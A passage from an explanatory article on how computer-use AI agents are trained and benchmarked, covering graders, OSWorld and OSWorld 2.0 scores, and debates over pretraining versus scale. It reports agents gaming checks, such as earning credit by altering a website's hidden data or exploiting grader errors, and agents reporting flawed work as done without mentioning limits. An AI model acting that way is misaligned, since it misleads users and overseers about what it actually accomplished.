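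Tasks can also be too easy. An agent with a 95% success rate on a task will succeed on all eight tries about two-thirds of the time, and it learns nothing from those groups either. At a 50% success rate, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. Alibaba therefore prioritizes tasks that its agent completes some of the time, and replaces those it has mastered with harder ones. Xue and colleagues likewise use most of their computing power on tasks where the agent's results vary.

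Partial credit can partly make up for a lack of successful attempts. CUA-Gym's checkers score attempts between 0 and 1, so two failed attempts can still earn different rewards. UI-TARS-2 uses a different algorithm, PPO, in which a second network estimates how well each attempt is likely to go. ByteDance found that PPO gave higher and steadier rewards than a method that compared attempts within a group. PPO still needs rewards that differ between attempts, because otherwise the second network has nothing useful to predict.

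### What "100,000 times" includes

When the interviewer asked what had changed since World of Bits, Chu said it was essentially the scale of the training. He didn't know the exact multiplier but guessed that it "must be like 100,000x or something in terms of compute". That would mean roughly a fourfold increase every year from 2017 to 2025.

Chu then mentioned the amount of training data "both in pre-training and RL", so his estimate seems to cover all of the model's training. The Decoder's version of the quotation omits this remark. Most of the model's training presumably had nothing to do with operating a computer, since the same model also had to learn to write, translate and program. The 2017 agent had no pretraining, so the estimate compares all the training of a general model with that of a small network built for web pages.

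The estimate therefore doesn't show how much computing power went into practising computer tasks. Fulford said that the data for reinforcement learning was "minuscule" compared with the pretraining data, but a small amount of data can still require a lot of computing power. A practice task may be only one sentence long, yet the agent may try it many times and process dozens of screenshots on each attempt.

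Chu's explanation also leaves out his team's two or three years of work on understanding web pages, which he mentioned elsewhere in the interview. That work was more than an increase in scale. His explanation doesn't separate computing power from pretraining either, and pretraining used much of that power.

### Graders as the new bottleneck

Sun said that OpenAI could reliably improve its agent on any task for which it could judge the result. Grading therefore limits what an agent can learn. The small pages of World of Bits had built-in checkers, but a general agent needs checkers for thousands of tasks in many programs. According to Wang and colleagues, an expert needs hours to prepare one practice task with its starting files and checker. *OSReward* (2026) adds that many real tasks have no result that a program can check.

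Wang and colleagues used AI agents to write the checkers for CUA-Gym. Suppose the task is to sort a table of invoices by date. One agent creates a starting file and a correctly finished file. A second agent writes a program to score the result, using the task and both files but without seeing the code that created them. The two agents revise their work until the scoring program can tell the finished file from the starting one. The work is split because an agent that wrote both parts would tend to check whether its own procedure had been followed, so its program might reject a different correct solution.

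The group then had language models review each task and another agent attempt it, and removed tasks that were unclear or impossible. This left 32,112 tasks in 110 applications, 94 of which were imitations of websites. The group used imitations because real sites require logins, limit traffic and can't be reset. The imitations leave out many problems that occur on real sites, such as slow connections and server errors.

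A checker of this kind checks only the final state, so an agent that deletes a document and recreates it gets the same score as one that edits it carefully. In Fulford's example, an agent asked to buy something might buy a hundred different versions to make sure the user was satisfied. A checker that only looked for the right item among the purchases would reward the agent. OpenAI's agent asks for permission before certain actions, and a separate monitor can stop it if something looks suspicious.

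Developers can instead have a language model look at the screenshots and judge whether the agent succeeded. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that general models could not do this reliably. ByteDance later trained UI-TARS-2 to grade its own attempts on open-ended web tasks. It tested the grader on 300 attempts that people had labelled, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of attempts the grader passed that had succeeded, and R is the share of successful attempts that the grader passed. UI-TARS-2 scored 83.8 out of 100 but still passed a fairly large number of failed attempts.

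Such mistakes do the most damage when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose a grader passes 80% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones. If the agent succeeds 12% of the time, nearly half of the rewarded attempts are failures. If it succeeds 60% of the time, only about 8% are. An agent that starts out better therefore receives more accurate rewards.

ByteDance's agent improved despite the grader's errors, and the company found no substantial signs that the agent had learned to fool the grader. ByteDance suggested that failed attempts often contain many correct steps, so rewarding them by mistake still does some good. But Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which false passes made training unstable. The outcome may depend on whether the errors are scattered or follow a pattern that the agent can exploit, as the CoastRunners agent exploited its targets.

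In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied why model graders make mistakes. They always included the one screenshot that settled the question, but the grader became less accurate as they added other screenshots from the same attempt. Adding the same amount of random noise did not have this effect. Their own grader therefore turns the attempt into a written timeline, then picks one screenshot at a time and checks it for a specific detail, such as whether a box is ticked.

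The researchers tested graders on 278 tasks chosen because their outcomes were hard to judge. Their small model had an F1 of 74.2, compared with 77.9 for a much more expensive system using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 82.2 for a human expert. The expert often disagreed with the official labels, so what counts as success may be unclear for some of these tasks.

Wan and colleagues also trained agents with rewards from either their model grader or hand-written checkers. On tasks the agents had not practised, those trained with the model grader succeeded 3.3 percentage points more often on average (standard error 1.15 points). Agents trained with the hand-written checkers did better on the practice tasks. They may have learned what those particular checkers would accept, although hand-written checkers also scored the final tests, which should have favoured these agents.

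The experiment used only 12 to 24 training and test tasks in each of three areas. The model grader also had the advantage of giving credit for individual steps. When Wan and colleagues limited it to pass or fail in one area, it still beat the hand-written checkers, 35.9% to 30.4%. Model graders can therefore compete with hand-written checkers, at least on a small scale.

Alibaba uses both checkers and model graders. It found that writing and testing checkers remained slow even with strong AI models, while model graders improved as the models did. It therefore uses a model grader to pick good steps for the demonstrations, including steps from failed attempts. Agents trained on these steps did at least as well as agents trained on complete attempts that passed a checker. For reinforcement learning, Alibaba still relies on checkers where it can build them, because the agent might learn to exploit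 a model grader's mistakes.

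## OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026 and what they leave out

OSWorld, the standard desktop benchmark, is a set of 369 computer tasks. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it with several partners in April 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Alibaba all report scores on it.

Each task starts on a virtual machine with particular files and programs already open. In one, a document is open in a word processor, and the agent has to copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor. When the agent stops, the software fetches the document and runs a small scoring program on it. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* lists 134 such programs. These programs check only the final state of the machine, so the agent can complete the task in any way. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent has to recognise this. A typical task takes a person about two minutes.

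In XLANG Lab's original tests, the best model completed 12.24% of the tasks, and people completed 72.36%. According to the OSWorld paper, the human testers were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their score is therefore a baseline for capable beginners. Someone who edits images every day would presumably do better on the image-editing tasks.

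### Two years of scores

The table shows some of the highest scores reported since then. Most of the dates and figures come from Steel.dev, which tracks published results.

| Date | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best early model | 12.24% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.76% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
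| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% |

Operator's 38.1% was still the best reported result in May 2025, according to *OSUniverse* (2025), a paper on another desktop benchmark. The last figure comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the results XLANG Lab has checked.

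Claude Opus 4.6 was the first general model in the table to pass the human score, by a third of a point. OSAgent, a more specialised system, had passed it earlier. Its developer, a start-up called TheAGI Company, reported a score of 76.26% in October 2025. The company had trained OSAgent partly on OSWorld's own virtual machines, which probably helped it more on this benchmark than it would on an unfamiliar computer.

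Small differences in the table mean little, because the companies did not all test the same way. Operator scored 32.6% when it had 50 steps per task and 38.1% with a different limit. Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, then 85.4% after revising its test software. That 5.8-point change is larger than most gaps between neighbouring rows.

### The repairs of July 2025

The benchmark also changed. XLANG Lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but users reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. According to the lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people spent two months fixing them.

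Many of the problems came from live websites. Some sites had started to block automated visitors, others had changed their layout, and a speed-test site had removed the export button that one task required. Booking tasks had gone out of date. On a slow machine, the setup program could try to place the cursor before the word processor had finished loading, which broke the task before the agent began.

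The instructions and checkers also had problems. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. The checker did not allow for the empty line between them, which an agent could reasonably change or leave alone. Checkers also rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the right answer in a different form. The team mostly corrected the checkers and left the tasks as they were, to keep new scores roughly comparable with old ones.

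XLANG Lab did not report a new human score for the repaired version and kept comparing agents with the original study's figure of about 72%. Faulty checkers may have rejected some of the students' correct solutions, in which case people would score higher on the repaired tasks. The size of the agents' lead over people is therefore uncertain, although it would take many faulty checks to account for a lead of 10 to 18 points.

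The success rate also leaves out how long a task takes. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, cites an earlier study that found agents took longer than people on OSWorld tasks.

### Workflows of an hour and a half

A two-minute task is a small part of anyone's job. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) contains 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

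One task is to submit an expense claim. The agent has to read the company's guide, find receipts in an e-mail account and match them with charges on a bank's website. The form requires employee details that aren't in the instruction, so the agent must look them up in an earlier claim. A new e-mail can arrive during the work and change what the agent should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by a language model that knows only a few relevant facts.

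XLANG Lab built 31 websites for these tasks, including an e-mail service and a bank. Using its own sites avoids the problems with live sites that had spoiled parts of the first OSWorld, and lets the scoring software check exactly what the agent changed. Two people completed each task to confirm it was possible. The lab also searched for ways to earn points without completing the task. In one draft task, the agent had to find the shortest walking route, but the scoring software checked only the places along the way and would have accepted a driving route.

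Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent fully completes a task if it passes all of them, and its partial score is the share of the available points it earned. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks, with an average partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. The same generation of agents scored 79–83% on the original OSWorld.

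The agents failed because they forgot conditions in the instruction, missed messages that arrived while they worked, guessed when they should have asked, or did not check the result, and rarely because they could not click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and correcting mistakes. A benchmark of two-minute tasks hardly tests for these weaknesses, because there is little to forget and little time for anything to change.

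The runs were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best setting, and GPT-5.5 about $25. If Opus 4.8 fully completes one task in five, each completed task costs about $350, not including the cost of checking which tasks it completed.

### Full completions and partial credit

Much higher OSWorld 2.0 scores appeared from August 2026, but those above 70% are partial scores. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for example, gives 72.6% without qualification. The results table on the same page labels it a partial score on the tasks that work without internet access, and doesn't include a full-completion rate.

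The two measures are easy to confuse. The company Simular announced a score of 73% for its agent Sai, which had fully completed 28.25% of the tasks, according to Steel.dev. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported the 73% as a success rate and concluded that people would need to step in on only the remaining 27% of tasks.

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark, reports both measures on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. It lists a full-completion rate of 44.33% for Claude Opus 5, the highest reported so far. The table compares this rate with other results. The figures for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic, as reported by Vellum, which makes software for building AI applications.

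| Agent | Who reported it | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.34% | 62.72% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.33% | 77.67% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks only | OpenAI | not given | 72.6% |

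Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at maximum effort, 13 points apart, without explaining why. The entries may use different versions of the tasks. As Steel.dev points out, a release on 8 August changed both the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic modified them further for Fable 5.1. The partial scores published for Opus 5 range from 68% to 78%, even at maximum effort. The best full-completion rate has clearly risen since June, and may have doubled, but the table doesn't show reliably which of the newest agents is best.

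A partial score is a poor guide to how many tasks an agent finished. Sai earned more partial credit than the lower entry for Opus 5 but completed fewer tasks. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 95% of them would complete 0.95²⁷, or 25%, of tasks with 27 checkpoints. At 78% per checkpoint, it would complete about one task in a thousand. Opus 5 does far better than that because it passes every checkpoint on some tasks and misses many on others.

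The two figures together also show how far the agent got on the tasks it failed. A completed task has a partial score of 100%, so the average on the others is

(partial score − full rate) / (1 − full rate).

This is (0.548 − 0.206) / 0.794, or 43%, for Opus 4.8, and 60% for the higher entry of Opus 5. The usefulness of an expense claim that is 60% done depends on what is missing or wrong. A person may be able to add a forgotten receipt in a minute, but a claim with the wrong amount may be worse than none, especially if the agent has already submitted it.

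The newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have no published scores on OSWorld 2.0. Both have scores on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks in which agents can use code as well as the screen. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gave 26.2% as the best score in July. Snorkel AI now lists 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on version 1.1. The exact gain is uncertain because the version changed, but scores have risen, as they have on OSWorld 2.0.

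Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations on the offline tasks, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person's median for the whole set is about 96 minutes, but the agent's average includes tasks it did not finish.

### Can a constant risk per step explain the drop?

Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on the original OSWorld and fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail, so task length may account for the whole difference.

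Suppose the agent has the same chance q of getting through each step without a fatal mistake. It then completes a task of n steps with probability qⁿ. Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps, so

q³⁰ = 0.834, which gives q ≈ 0.994.

That is a risk of about 0.6% per step. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 take about 318 steps, and the same risk predicts a success rate of

q³¹⁸ = 0.834^(318/30) ≈ 0.146,

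or about 15%. The actual figure was 20.6%. With only 108 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 318 steps are the average for a different model, Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time. Opus 4.8 took 190.5 steps when it worked that way. The formula predicts a score of 32% for that many steps, but Opus 4.8 completed 18.5% of tasks. Its score of 20.6% comes from a setting in which it could send several actions at once. There it used 481.8 actions per task, for which the formula predicts 5%.

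For Opus 4.7, the step count and the score at least come from the same runs. If its score on the original OSWorld was in the 79–83% range that XLANG Lab gives for these agents, the formula predicts between 8% and 14% for OSWorld 2.0, where the model completed 13.9% of tasks.

The calculation also treats every mistake as fatal, although agents recover from some. It assumes that steps in both benchmarks are equally risky, although a step in OSWorld 2.0 may depend on something the agent read 200 steps earlier. It also treats every task as average in length. If half the tasks took 118 steps and half took 518, the average would still be 318, but the predicted success rate would rise from 15% to 27%, because the rate would rise more on the short tasks than it would fall on the long ones. An agent that gets lost also takes more steps, so the step count is partly a result of failure.

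XLANG Lab's results by task length provide another check on the formula. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model shown exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. Success falls with length, as the formula predicts, but the rate for the shortest tasks is much lower than predicted. If steps grow in proportion to a person's time, a 45-minute task takes about 150 steps, and the formula predicts that Opus 4.7 would complete 31–40% of such tasks and more of the shorter ones.

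Even the shortest tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are harder than their length would suggest, probably because they hide information or change while the agent works. Assuming a constant risk of failure per step gives a fair first guess for the average, but it mixes the effect of longer tasks with that of harder ones. An agent that made fewer mistakes per click would still fail the expense-claim task if it never noticed the new e-mail.

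### Where agents go wrong

A benchmark that checks only the final state gives the same score to an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the last. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracks agents step by step. The benchmark, developed at Nvidia, has 305 tasks divided into 2,814 smaller goals, most of which the agent can reach only after completing the previous one. People labelled more than 67,000 steps in recorded attempts. The researchers used these labels to test a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge, and then used it to score the agents.

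Claude Opus 4.8 was the best agent, completing every feasible goal in 77.7% of tasks. The next table shows how often three agents' actions brought them closer to a goal, and how many steps they needed per goal reached.

| Agent | Clicks | Dragging and moving | Keyboard | Steps per completed goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 6.7 |
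| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 4.9 |

Dragging remains the weakest of these skills, as it was in ComponentBench's tests of sliders and movable dividers. It improved greatly between the two Claude models, and Wang and colleagues suspect that Anthropic trained the newer one specifically on pointer movements. The percentages don't directly measure skill, because trying many things and checking work often both add steps that bring an agent no closer to the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower share of useful actions than Opus 4.8 but reached each goal in fewer steps.

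The judge is also less reliable at deciding whether a single step helped than whether the agent reached a goal. It agreed with people about goals 94.1% of the time, almost as often as two people agreed with each other. For single steps, it scored 74.7 on a scale where people scored 94.1. Small differences between agents in the table could therefore come from the judge's errors.

Agents also waste effort in ways that a final check misses. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 reached every goal but spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the task. When a goal was impossible, such as when a menu lacked the necessary option, Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on it, while Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. On a real computer, 40 steps of trial and error could change settings the user wanted to keep.

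OSWorld-Pro also includes unfamiliar versions of Linux, the operating system that OSWorld uses. Openly available models did much worse on these than on the standard benchmark. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, and 10.1% on the tasks with unfamiliar systems. It often missed the button it was trying to click. Opus 4.8 scored 68.4% on those tasks and 78.6% on tasks that test less common programs. Wang and colleagues suggest that training environments seldom include these systems, so the models have to generalise from the usual desktop. MiniMax M3 can pass the old human baseline without having learned to use computers in general, a problem OpenAI also had with Universe.

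### Using the screen or going around it

Many agents can both click and run code. To change the dates in a hundred rows of a spreadsheet, an agent can edit the cells in the spreadsheet program or write a short script that changes the file directly. OSWorld's checker receives the same file either way. A high score may therefore reflect skill at programming, which language models are very good at, and be weak evidence that they can use a screen.

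Steelman Labs made this objection in July 2026, describing agents as avoiding the interface and using large amounts of computation to work around clicks. It considered larger models and more computation a dead end. There is good evidence that agents do avoid the interface. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% each on code and the screen. XLANG Lab also found attempts that appeared to earn credit by changing a website's hidden data directly, without solving the intended problem.

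If the user only wants the file changed, a script works well, often better than using the screen. But an agent that depends on code can't operate a program that it can control only through the screen.

Results without special code tools answer part of the objection. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified in August 2026 with no separate channel for code and no accessibility tree. But the OSWorld desktop includes a terminal, so an agent that can only click and type can still open it and run commands. The score shows that the agent could operate the machine from the screen, but not how much of the work it did through menus and buttons.

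A test from December 2026 closes this gap. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw only screenshots and acted through clicks and keystrokes in a browser. They had no terminal, no direct access to the files and no accessibility tree. Reading the page's code would not have helped much, because these programs draw a spreadsheet's cells as a picture. A program that used no AI then checked the saved files item by item.

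GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. This average includes partial credit, so an agent can score 98% without completing 98% of the tasks perfectly. Opus 5.5 got every item right on 50 of the 52 tasks. Nearly all the points that the leading agents lost came from two tasks that required following a drawn line.

Five of the seven agents that Artificial Analysis examined in detail lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. They lost points mostly by misreading something on the screen. Retrying often didn't help, because agents tended to misread the same items each time. They also seldom noticed their mistakes. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

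This result refutes the strongest version of the objection, that agents score well only because they avoid the screen. In 2017, an agent that could see a small web page and receive matched words from the page's code still couldn't log in. The best agents of 2026 can edit an office document using only pictures of the screen. Artificial Analysis had meant to publish the tasks as a benchmark, but found no fair way to make them hard enough to separate the best models.

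However, the test covers only three programs, which are among the most widely used in the world, so training data must contain many descriptions and pictures of them. The tasks are also much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Judging by how fast the models produce text, Opus 5.5 needed about 8 minutes per task and GPT-6.1 Terra about 2. The results therefore don't show that an agent could learn an obscure program from its screen, or keep track of an expense claim for an hour and a half.

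Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks with code tools in place of the browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and their costs fell by a half to two-thirds. Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 per attempt with code and $2.90 in the browser, and GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.087 and $0.17. On a separate set of 25 longer banking tasks, code was about 80% cheaper for Terra. An agent with access to both will usually have good reason to choose code, even if it can use the screen well. A benchmark that allows both therefore shows whether the agent can complete the work, but how well it uses a screen can only be measured without the code tools.

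## Which missing ingredient explains the early failure

Computer-control agents can now edit office documents from screenshots. Their developers have more reliable environments, more recordings of people at work and far more computing power than developers had in 2017, and they can start from pretrained models. Several researchers have said which difference they think mattered most, but they disagree.

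### Five explanations and what they predict

In 2018 OpenAI blamed the early failure on Universe's slow and unreliable infrastructure. If slowness and unreliability were the main obstacle, the same algorithms should have done well once OpenAI removed those faults.

Andrej Karpathy, one of the World of Bits researchers, blames the lack of pretraining. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project had come "way too early" and that OpenAI shouldn't have been working on it. Karpathy thinks rewards are too sparse for an agent that starts out acting at random. It first needs good representations, which are a network's internal ways of encoding what it sees, such as the difference between a button and a heading. "You have to get the language model first," he said. If he is right, training from scratch should keep failing even in excellent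 environments, and a pretrained agent should be able to learn from rewards that are too sparse for an agent starting at random.

Karpathy had given the same explanation three years earlier, before Anthropic and OpenAI released their agents, so it was not only hindsight. In a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Andrej Karpathy*, he described an agent that had to find the correct booking by chance, without knowing how to read or what a booking was. He expected that starting from GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, would make the problem tractable, although he thought that working from pixels was still impractical. His explanation leaves out the 17 hours of demonstrations that the published agent copied before it began to practise, but these added only four points to its score.

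John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who invented the PPO algorithm, discussed Universe in a December 2025 interview with the software company Cursor. According to TeamDay's summary of the interview, *John Schulman*, he thinks the idea was right but about a decade too early, and that the models of the time didn't generalise. General models passed the human score on OSWorld in 2026, a decade after Universe's release. His view implies that training on many environments together should work once models can carry skills from one to another. ByteDance's results fit this, since its agent practised mostly in a browser but also improved on desktops and phones. But Schulman's explanation doesn't identify what gives a model this ability, so it describes the failure more than it explains it.

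Casey Chu of OpenAI attributed the change mainly to scale, guessing at roughly 100,000 times more compute. If computing power was the missing ingredient, the methods of 2017 should have kept improving as developers gave them more of it. Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind thought the 2017 agent had lacked human demonstrations. They tested this directly by using much the same method with far more recorded demonstrations, and it worked on the small web pages.

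These explanations are partly about different failures, so they conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI was explaining poor results on Universe, where most of its published successes were in games. Humphreys and colleagues were explaining low scores on MiniWoB. Karpathy and Schulman were looking back at the larger goal of a general agent, and Chu was comparing systems built eight years apart.

### The explanations against the experiments

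The table compares the five explanations with the experiments. It also includes better search, which is not one of the five but which Liu and colleagues showed to be effective in 2018. "Small pages" means MiniWoB and its enlarged version.

| Ingredient | Did adding it alone help? | Did any agent succeed without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable environments (OpenAI) | Too little. In Gym Retro, OpenAI's agents reached at most 42% of the human score on new Sonic levels. | Partly. DeepMind's agent matched people on pages that ran in real time, but its rewards were reliable. |
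| Pretraining (Karpathy) | Yes. It raised Pix2Act's score after cloning from 17.1 to 66.5. In Minecraft, it raised the reward from almost nothing to about 13. | On small pages, yes (DeepMind's agent). On unfamiliar software, no. |
| Ability to generalise (Schulman) | Unknown, because nobody can add it separately. | On tasks the agent had practised, yes. On unfamiliar software, no. |
| Computing power (Chu) | Not reliably. On Sonic, training beyond about 50 million steps no longer raised test scores. | On small pages, yes (Liu and colleagues' agent). On unfamiliar software, no. |
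| Demonstrations (Humphreys and colleagues) | Only partly. DeepMind's agent succeeded 32.0% of the time after cloning alone and 93.5% after practice as well. | Yes. Gur and colleagues' agent booked flights on a mock page without any. |
| Better search | Yes. It raised success on an e-mail task from 43% to 99% with the same ten demonstrations. | Yes (DeepMind's agent). |

Agents succeeded on the small pages without pretraining, without human demonstrations or without enormous computing power, though no single agent lacked all three. The low scores of 2017 therefore had several possible remedies. OpenAI and Stanford could probably have solved most of the pages either by collecting more recordings or by searching more cleverly.

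Unfamiliar software is a different matter. Every agent that handles it reasonably well starts from a pretrained model and has had a great deal of computing power spent on it. Nobody has succeeded with only one of the two, so the table can't show which mattered more. A rough calculation helps here. If an agent makes N attempts at a task of n steps and gets each step right with probability q, its expected number of successes is

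N · qⁿ.

Spending more computing power on practice increases N, while pretraining increases q. Take the clicking agent from the earlier World of Bits calculation, which chose the right action one time in 300. If it makes 100,000 times as many attempts, it can handle only

log(100,000) / log(300) ≈ 2.0

more steps with the same expected number of successes. An agent that had earned just enough rewards to learn a three-step task could now learn a five-step one.

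A better starting point makes a much larger difference. Suppose pretraining raises the chance of a correct step from 30% to 80%. On an 11-step flight search, the agent then succeeds

(0.8 / 0.3)¹¹ ≈ 48,000

times as often. On a 20-step task, it succeeds about 330 million times as often. These numbers are only illustrative, because real pages forgive some mistakes and agents improve as they practise. They still show that more attempts are a poor substitute for a better start, and that the disadvantage grows with the length of the task.

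The Minecraft experiment supports the same conclusion. Karpathy accepts that brute force worked for Go and for the video game Dota, at great expense. In such games a program can play against copies of itself and win about half the time, so it gets plenty of rewards from the beginning. A program learning to book a flight has no comparable source of early rewards.

Chu could accept all of this, because his estimate seems to include the computing power spent on pretraining. If so, computing power was the missing ingredient in 2017 mainly because pretraining needs so much of it.

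### Language or pretraining of any kind

Karpathy said the language model has to come first, a stronger claim than that an agent needs some kind of pretraining. OpenAI's Minecraft agent is evidence against the stronger claim, because it learned long sequences of actions from video without a language model. But it could hardly follow instructions. Pix2Act is an intermediate case, because during pretraining on screenshots the network had to write out the words on each page, so it was learning some language.

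Patel put a related objection to Karpathy, drawing on the views of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Animals make sense of the world without language or labels, so perhaps a program could learn to understand a computer screen from scratch. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. A zebra can run minutes after birth because evolution has built in the ability, and he regards pretraining as a crude but practical replacement for evolution. This is a good argument for pretraining, but not for pretraining on language in particular, because the zebra's built-in abilities don't involve language.

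He also distinguished the factual knowledge a model gets from pretraining on text from the general procedures it learns there, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in its input. He suspects that models rely too much on the knowledge and would do better with less of it. If the procedures are what matters, other kinds of data might supply them too.

### An agent pretrained on screen recordings

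The ideal test would be an agent with an enormous amount of pretraining and no language. Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco company, has come closest with FDM-1, an agent it released in February 2026. The company's paper, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, describes a larger version of the method OpenAI used for Minecraft.

The company began with 40,000 hours of screen recordings for which contractors had supplied the key presses and mouse movements, about 20 times as much as OpenAI had for Minecraft. It trained a labelling model on these recordings, used that model to label 11 million hours of video, and then trained FDM-1 on part of this video.

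Labelling is harder on a desktop than in Minecraft because some actions don't immediately change the screen. Copying a sentence, for example, becomes visible only when the person pastes it. The labelling model therefore starts with the actions it predicts with the most confidence, then uses them to infer the others.

An agent doing computer work also needs to remember much more than one playing a short game. OpenAI's Minecraft agent could take in only six seconds of video at a time. Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 can take in about 1 hour and 40 minutes at 30 frames a second, because the company built a network that heavily compresses the frames. FDM-1 doesn't write out any reasoning before it acts.

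In the three main demonstrations the company published, FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D design program Blender, found a bug in a mock banking app by trying unusual sequences of actions, and steered a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. In a discussion on the forum Hacker News, *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (nee1r, 2026), the company's developers said they gave the agent a few examples and a checkpoint at each step of the Blender task, so it didn't have to complete the whole sequence unaided. They also said they trained it on about 45 minutes of one developer's driving before it steered the car.

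In the driving test, Standard Intelligence trained FDM-1 and a second model on the same driving data. The second model had the same network for processing video but no pretraining on computer use. FDM-1 started out with 50% accuracy at predicting whether the driver would press left, right or no key, well ahead of the second model, and it improved faster with more data. Learning to predict what people do at a computer had apparently helped it with driving too.

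Standard Intelligence also compared the automatically labelled video with its contractors' recordings. The video gave better results on hitting targets and operating controls, but typing and verbal understanding improved more slowly with it than with the recordings. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors by the labelling model. Another possible explanation is that the agent learns pointing easily from video but has more difficulty learning language from it. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

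However, FDM-1 is not a clean test of pretraining without language. The company says it used "no language model transfer", meaning that it didn't start from an existing language model. But according to a note in the same report, it used about 1.25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of transcripts, partly to give the agent some grasp of language. For comparison, Patel puts the training data for Llama 3, a language model from Meta, at 15 trillion tokens. The recordings must also be full of text, and one test of the video network measured how well it could transcribe text from the screen.

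It is also hard to judge how capable FDM-1 is, because Standard Intelligence reported results only on its own tests, not on OSWorld or any other public benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, an agent built on a language model, passed the human score on OSWorld in the same month that Standard Intelligence argued such agents couldn't handle long tasks or scale up to become competent. FDM-1 shows that an agent can learn real computer skills without first being a language model, but there is no evidence yet that it can match agents built on one.

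Karpathy evidently takes the approach seriously, since Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* lists him among the company's private investors and advisers. The update also announces $75 million in new funding. The company thinks it has solved the data problem and is now limited by computing power.

Standard Intelligence also faced some of the same engineering problems as Universe. FDM-1's training included no delay, so the company had to keep the time from screen to action down to 11 milliseconds, compared with about 150 for a Universe agent on the public internet. The company runs 80,000 virtual machines for testing and can copy a machine's exact state onto a new one, so thousands of attempts can start from the same point.

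A second company has reported progress without emphasizing text. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes an agent pretrained on a vast amount of internet video that can pursue new goals at test time. If this result carries over to office software, video pretraining may not need a language model to produce an agent that people can direct, but Minecraft goals are much simpler than filing an expense claim.

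### Knowing what to do and seeing where to do it

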